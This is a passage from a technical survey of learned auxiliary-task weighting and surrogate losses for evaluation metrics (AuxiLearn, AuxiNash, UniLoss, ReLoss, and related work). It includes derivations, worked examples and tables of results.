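where H is the matrix of second derivatives of T with respect to W. Solving for dW\*/dφ and applying the chain rule gives

dA/dφ = −∇A × H⁻¹ × ∂(∇T)/∂φ.

Take a model with one parameter w. Its main training loss is ½(w − 3)², its auxiliary loss is ½(w − 1)² with weight φ, and its held-out loss A is ½(w − 2)². Training gives w = (3 + φ)/(1 + φ), which is 3 at φ = 0. At that point ∇A = 1, H = 1 and the last factor is w − 1 = 2, so dA/dφ = −2. Increasing φ therefore lowers the held-out loss, so the weight should rise. At φ = 1, training gives w = 2, which minimizes the held-out loss.

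For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. AuxiLearn avoids inverting it by using the series

H⁻¹ = α[1 + (1 − αH) + (1 − αH)² + …],

which converges for small α when H is positive definite. It keeps the first few terms, which need only products of H with a vector. It also doesn't wait for training to finish, but takes several steps on W, then one on φ, and repeats. Navon and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that this converges, although training was stable in their experiments.

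The paper's formula for whether a single new auxiliary task would help should use the gradient of the auxiliary loss. As printed, it uses the gradient of the total training loss, which is zero once the main task has converged, so the formula always gives zero. With the correction, the task helps if the derivative is negative, as in the example.

### A weighting that varies by example

By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is

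∇ℓ_main + Σⱼ (∂g/∂ℓⱼ) ∇ℓⱼ,

where j runs over the main task too. If g is linear, every example gets the same weights at a given moment. If g is nonlinear, the weights depend on the example's own losses. In one experiment Navon and colleagues learned linear weights on products of losses for indoor scenes, where the tasks were labelling each pixel (segmentation) and estimating depth and surface direction. Two of the three largest weights at the end were on the squared segmentation loss S² and the product SD with the depth loss. With g = aS² + bSD, the extra weight on segmentation is 2aS + bD, so a pixel counts for more if the model also misjudges its depth.

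SLGrad, described in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also sets such weights, but without a loss network. It scales each example according to how well its gradient aligns with the main task's gradient on validation data.

AuxiLearn keeps g monotone by resetting negative network weights to zero, so a higher loss on any task never lowers the total. The network can still ignore a task. Removing the constraint made training harder to stabilise and lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 46.3% in the bird test below.

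The constraint also makes g convex in the losses, an effect the paper does not mention. The network's activation function, softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is increasing and convex, so applying it to a convex function gives a convex function, and non-negative sums of convex functions are convex too. The weight on a loss therefore never falls as that loss rises, if the other losses stay fixed. This g can put more emphasis on hard examples, but it cannot level off when a loss is suspiciously large, the way losses designed for wrong labels do.

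### Where the gain on bird species came from

The main test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph also has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as bill shape, which served as auxiliary tasks. The model saw attribute labels for every training image but species labels for only a few. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Training loss | 5 species labels per class | 10 per class | All labels |
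|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 35.5 | 54.8 | 75.2 |
| Equal weights | 41.5 | 55.4 | 70.2 |
| AuxiLearn, linear | 41.7 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| AuxiLearn, deep linear | 45.8 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| AuxiLearn, nonlinear | 47.1 | 59.0 | 74.9 |

The deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so it can express only weighted sums. The nonlinear network beat the linear one by 5.4 points with 5 labels per class and by 4.3 points with 10. The deep linear network achieved 4.1 and 2.3 points of those gains, so most of the gain with 5 labels and about half of the gain with 10 did not require a nonlinear combination.

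The extra layers change how the weights move. Suppose a task's weight is a product ab with a = b. Gradient descent on a and b then changes the weight at a speed proportional to the weight itself, so large weights adjust quickly and small ones barely move. With 312 attributes, this may help training concentrate on a few useful ones, though Navon and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They tested whether the final loss network is a good loss by itself by freezing the best nonlinear network and training new models on it with ten random seeds. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 40.0%, slightly below the 41.5% for the equally weighted sum. The benefit therefore came from changing the loss during training, and the final network was not a better surrogate than that sum.

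*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason. When training continues from the current model after each outer step, as in AuxiLearn, the model can absorb a surprising amount of information about the held-out objective, even through a handful of outer parameters. This would not inflate the test accuracy, because the test images are separate. But a new model trained with the frozen network would not have that information.

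The effective learning rate is another complication, since g also takes the main loss as an input and can change its weight. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In its linear model, with weight β on the auxiliary task and 1 − β on the main one, the main error is

ε₀(1 − β − ρ²β(1 − 2β)),

where ρ measures how closely the tasks are related. At ρ = 0 the error is ε₀(1 − β), so even an unrelated task seems to help, because its weight slows down learning from noisy main labels.

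On segmentation of indoor scenes (NYUv2), nonlinearity made almost no difference. Mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes) was 20.04% for the linear combination and 20.09% for the nonlinear one, with standard errors above 0.3. A convolutional network that takes in the losses of neighbouring pixels reached 20.54%.

### Later comparisons

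Three of AuxiLearn's developers were also behind a later test that was much less favourable to it. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, compared it with their new method, AuxiNash. The table gives the main-task results in percent, as mean IoU for the two scene datasets and accuracy for CIFAR-10:

| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels |
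|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 38.30 | 48.64 | 79.31 |
| Plain sum | 38.43 | 37.66 | 83.17 |
| AuxiLearn | 38.63 | 36.18 | 82.83 |
| Nash-MTL | 39.83 | 51.14 | 86.69 |
| AuxiNash | 40.79 | 52.52 | 87.01 |

AuxiLearn scored close to the plain sum on NYUv2 and CIFAR-10. On Cityscapes it scored below the plain sum, and both did far worse than ignoring the auxiliary tasks.

AuxiNash learns only one preference pₜ per task, and a bargaining rule combines the tasks' gradients gₜ. If G is the matrix whose columns are those gradients, the rule uses the positive weights α that satisfy GᵀGα = p/α, with the division taken entry by entry. When the gradients are at right angles, αₜ = √pₜ/‖gₜ‖, so the rule divides each gradient by its length, as the normalising methods in the previous section do, and multiplies it by the learned factor √pₜ. Nash-MTL, which fixes all the preferences at the same value,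 achieved most of the gain. In these tests, how training handled conflicting gradients mattered more than how flexible the loss function was.

Two 2026 papers use the bilevel set-up to learn linear weights on sources of text. *Less is More* weights the domains in a large model's pre-training data. *Select-then-differentiate* trains the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a clean and a noisy source, and every learned weighting it tests beats equal weights.

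### Learning the metric from known surrogates

AuxiLearn's outer level still minimises a surrogate, the main task's cross-entropy. Other methods aim at the evaluation metric itself, such as the error rate or the F-measure. Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, assume that someone can compute the metric for any model but may not know its formula. They write it as

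metric = F(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K) + slack,

where the ℓₖ are known convex surrogates, F is an unknown function that never falls when a surrogate rises, and the slack is whatever F cannot capture. The surrogates might be the average hinge losses on positive and on negative examples. Each round has four steps:

1. Perturb the model's parameters at random many times, and record how the metric and the surrogates change.
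2. Fit a linear function that predicts the change in the metric from the changes in the surrogates. Its coefficients estimate the gradient of F.
3. Take a small step against that gradient, which gives a target value for each surrogate.
4. Train the model towards the targets, penalising only surrogates that are above theirs.

If F and the surrogates are smooth, the method provably approaches a point where the gradient of F(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K) with respect to the model's parameters is small. The remaining error depends on the slack and the quality of the gradient estimates.

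One experiment targeted the 0-1 loss directly. The training labels were only proxies, such as whether two business listings share a phone number instead of whether they describe the same business, but a small validation set had the true labels. The test error rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Adult (census data) | Business listings |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on proxy labels | 33.3 | 34.0 |
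| Same, with threshold chosen on validation data | 32.2 | 25.1 |
| Adaptive, hinge surrogates | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Adaptive, sigmoid surrogates | 31.4 | 23.6 |

Moving the threshold alone produced most of the gain on the business listings, and Jiang and colleagues argue that every experiment on custom metrics should include this baseline.

With convex surrogates and a linear model, the unknown F adds less flexibility than it seems to, because if any model minimises F, at least one such model also minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates. To see why, call a list of K surrogate values reachable if some model's losses are no higher than those values. The reachable lists form a convex set, because the model halfway between two others has losses no higher than the average of theirs. F never falls when a surrogate rises, so some best list lies on the lower edge of this set. A flat surface touches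 the set at that point without cutting through it, and its slopes give the weights, which are non-negative.

So a nonlinear F chooses the weights but does not reach a better model. With one surrogate for positives and one for negatives, only their relative weight has to be searched. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) handles such metrics by weighting each kind of error, and gives H-consistency bounds for its surrogates. The argument about F does not cover the sigmoid surrogates, which are not convex and gave the lowest error on the business listings.

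### Replacing the metric with a smooth copy

*Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make a metric differentiable: smoothing its formula by hand and training a neural network to imitate it.

*Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) takes the second approach. The F-measure is not a sum over examples, so the learned loss works on a whole batch. One network, g, turns each example's label and prediction into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists over the batch, so the order of the examples makes no difference, and a second network, h, turns the average into a loss. Training alternates between 3 steps that update the model to lower the learned loss and 10 steps that fit the loss to the true metric around the model's current predictions.

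When the metric was the error rate, the learned loss beat cross-entropy on five of nine datasets, tied on one and lost on three. It reduced the error from 4.8% to 0.7% on one dataset and from 3.6% to 1.6% on another, but on the other seven the two losses differed by at most one percentage point. Judging by the class proportions the paper lists, both losses did worse on two datasets, fraud detection and insurance claims, than always predicting the more common label.

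The paper's convergence theorem concerns the minimum of the learned loss, not that of the true metric. It also assumes that only one setting of the loss network fits best, which is false for a neural network because swapping two hidden units leaves its output unchanged. A perfect fit would also be undesirable, because a learned loss that matched the error rate exactly would be just as flat. The method therefore depends on the network smoothing out the steps in the error rate.

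*A Unified Framework of Surrogate Loss by Refactoring and Interpolation* (Liu, Wang and Deng, 2020) introduces UniLoss, which smooths the metric's formula and has no learned parameters. UniLoss rewrites the metric as a function of yes/no comparisons between scores. For example, an image is classified correctly if its true class scores higher than every other class. UniLoss replaces each comparison with a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. It then estimates the metric at these outputs from its known values at sampled combinations of 0s and 1s, called anchors, weighting each anchor by one over its distance from the outputs.

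With a single comparison and both anchors, the estimated accuracy equals the sigmoid's value, so one minus the estimate is the sigmoid loss. With more comparisons, the estimate can fall when a comparison improves. For example, with one image, two wrong classes and all four anchors, sigmoids of 0.5 and 0.1 give an estimated accuracy of 0.166. Raising the first sigmoid to 0.95 cannot reduce the true accuracy, but it lowers the estimate to 0.094 because the point is now very close to an anchor with accuracy 0. The loss is therefore not monotone in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues give no calibration guarantee. In practice, UniLoss matched cross-entropy, with 91.64% against 91.49% on CIFAR-10 and 65.92% against 65.90% on CIFAR-100, though it trained for five times as long on CIFAR-100.

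*Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces ReLoss, a loss network trained so that ranking batches of predictions by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the metric. It does not try to match the metric's values. For classification, the network takes the same input as cross-entropy, the model's output for the correct class, so it is a learned version of the reshaping functions applied to a single prediction's loss. The network is trained only once, on random data and the outputs of earlier models, which takes half a GPU-hour. Grabocka and colleagues' method keeps refitting its loss, and took 28 hours on its largest dataset.

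Cross-entropy already had a rank correlation of 0.957 with accuracy, and ReLoss raised it to 0.984. On ImageNet, adding ReLoss to cross-entropy raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 76.8%, but ReLoss alone gave 75.9%. A high rank correlation is evidently not enough to make a loss trainable. For example, the error rate has a perfect rank correlation with itself but no useful gradient. The gains were larger where the usual loss tracks the metric poorly. In locating body joints, ReLoss raised the correlation from 0.467 to 0.860 and average precision with one standard network from 70.4 to 71.9.

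### Overfitting the held-out set

A flexible enough combining function can overfit the held-out examples. On CUB, AuxiLearn worked best with about 20 held-out images, but the first layer of its loss network connects 313 input losses to 10 units and so has 3,130 weights.

Having few parameters doesn't prevent overfitting either. Navon and colleagues give an example with one model parameter W and one outer parameter φ. The model labels x by rounding cos(Wx) up to 0 or 1, and the auxiliary loss is (φ − W)². This family of models has infinite VC dimension, meaning it can label some arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. So for any labels, even random ones, on suitable training and held-out points, some W fits them all. If φ is set to that value, the same W makes both the main training loss and the auxiliary loss zero, so training finds it. The paper presents this as a reason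 to use a separate held-out set, but in the example φ fits the held-out labels as well. Most of the problem comes from the model family, which has infinite VC dimension even without the auxiliary loss.

For more ordinary models, *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between the held-out loss and the expected loss on new data. When the outer level follows gradients through the training steps, the bound shrinks as 1/m with m held-out examples, but it grows as a power of the number of outer steps and, in general, exponentially with the number of inner steps. This bound does not cover implicit gradients, which AuxiLearn uses. For trying N fixed settings and keeping the best, the bound is √(ln N/(2m)) if the loss lies between 0 and 1, which gives 0.13 for 1,000 combinations compared on 200 examples.

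Their experiments reproduced the problem. With many inner and outer steps, the held-out loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Random search over fixed settings did not overfit, but it could not lower the held-out loss much when there were about 200,000 outer parameters. With fewer parameters, both methods fitted the held-out data well, and random search had the lower test loss. Penalising large parameters at either level usually reduced the overfitting.

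Holding out data also hurts performance when labels are scarce. Shamsian and colleagues found that reserving 10% of the training data for the outer level lowered AuxiNash's result on NYUv2 from 40.79% to 38.94%, compared with using separate batches from the full training set. But in a small regression example, AuxiLearn ended up weighting only the main task when the outer level used the training data, as one would expect, since minimising the main training loss directly is the best way to lower it.

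### Monotone but not calibrated

The calibration test for functions of several losses applied to losses on the same prediction. When each loss belongs to a different task, a smooth, increasing combination can still give the wrong decision on the main one. Suppose that, at some input, the main and auxiliary labels are (+,+) with probability 0.6, (−,+) with probability 0.2 and (−,−) with probability 0.2. With logistic losses, combine them as

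ℓ_main + ℓ_aux + 2 ℓ_main ℓ_aux.

The minimum is at a main score of about −0.39 and an auxiliary score of about 1.64, so the prediction for the main task is −, although + is right 60% of the time. The auxiliary loss averages 0.18 on examples whose main label is + and 1.00 on the others. The product term therefore gives the main loss a weight of 1.36 on the first group and 2.99 on the second, and this difference outweighs the first group's higher probability. The plain sum gives a main score of 0.41 and correctly predicts +.

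With enough data, the outer level would not select this combination, because it raises the main task's cross-entropy at that input from 0.673 to 0.750. But with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the main loss alone gives the best classifier, so a learned combination cannot improve on it. Learned combinations are meant for small samples, where the held-out loss is a single average over a few examples and can easily fail to reveal a wrong decision at one kind of input.
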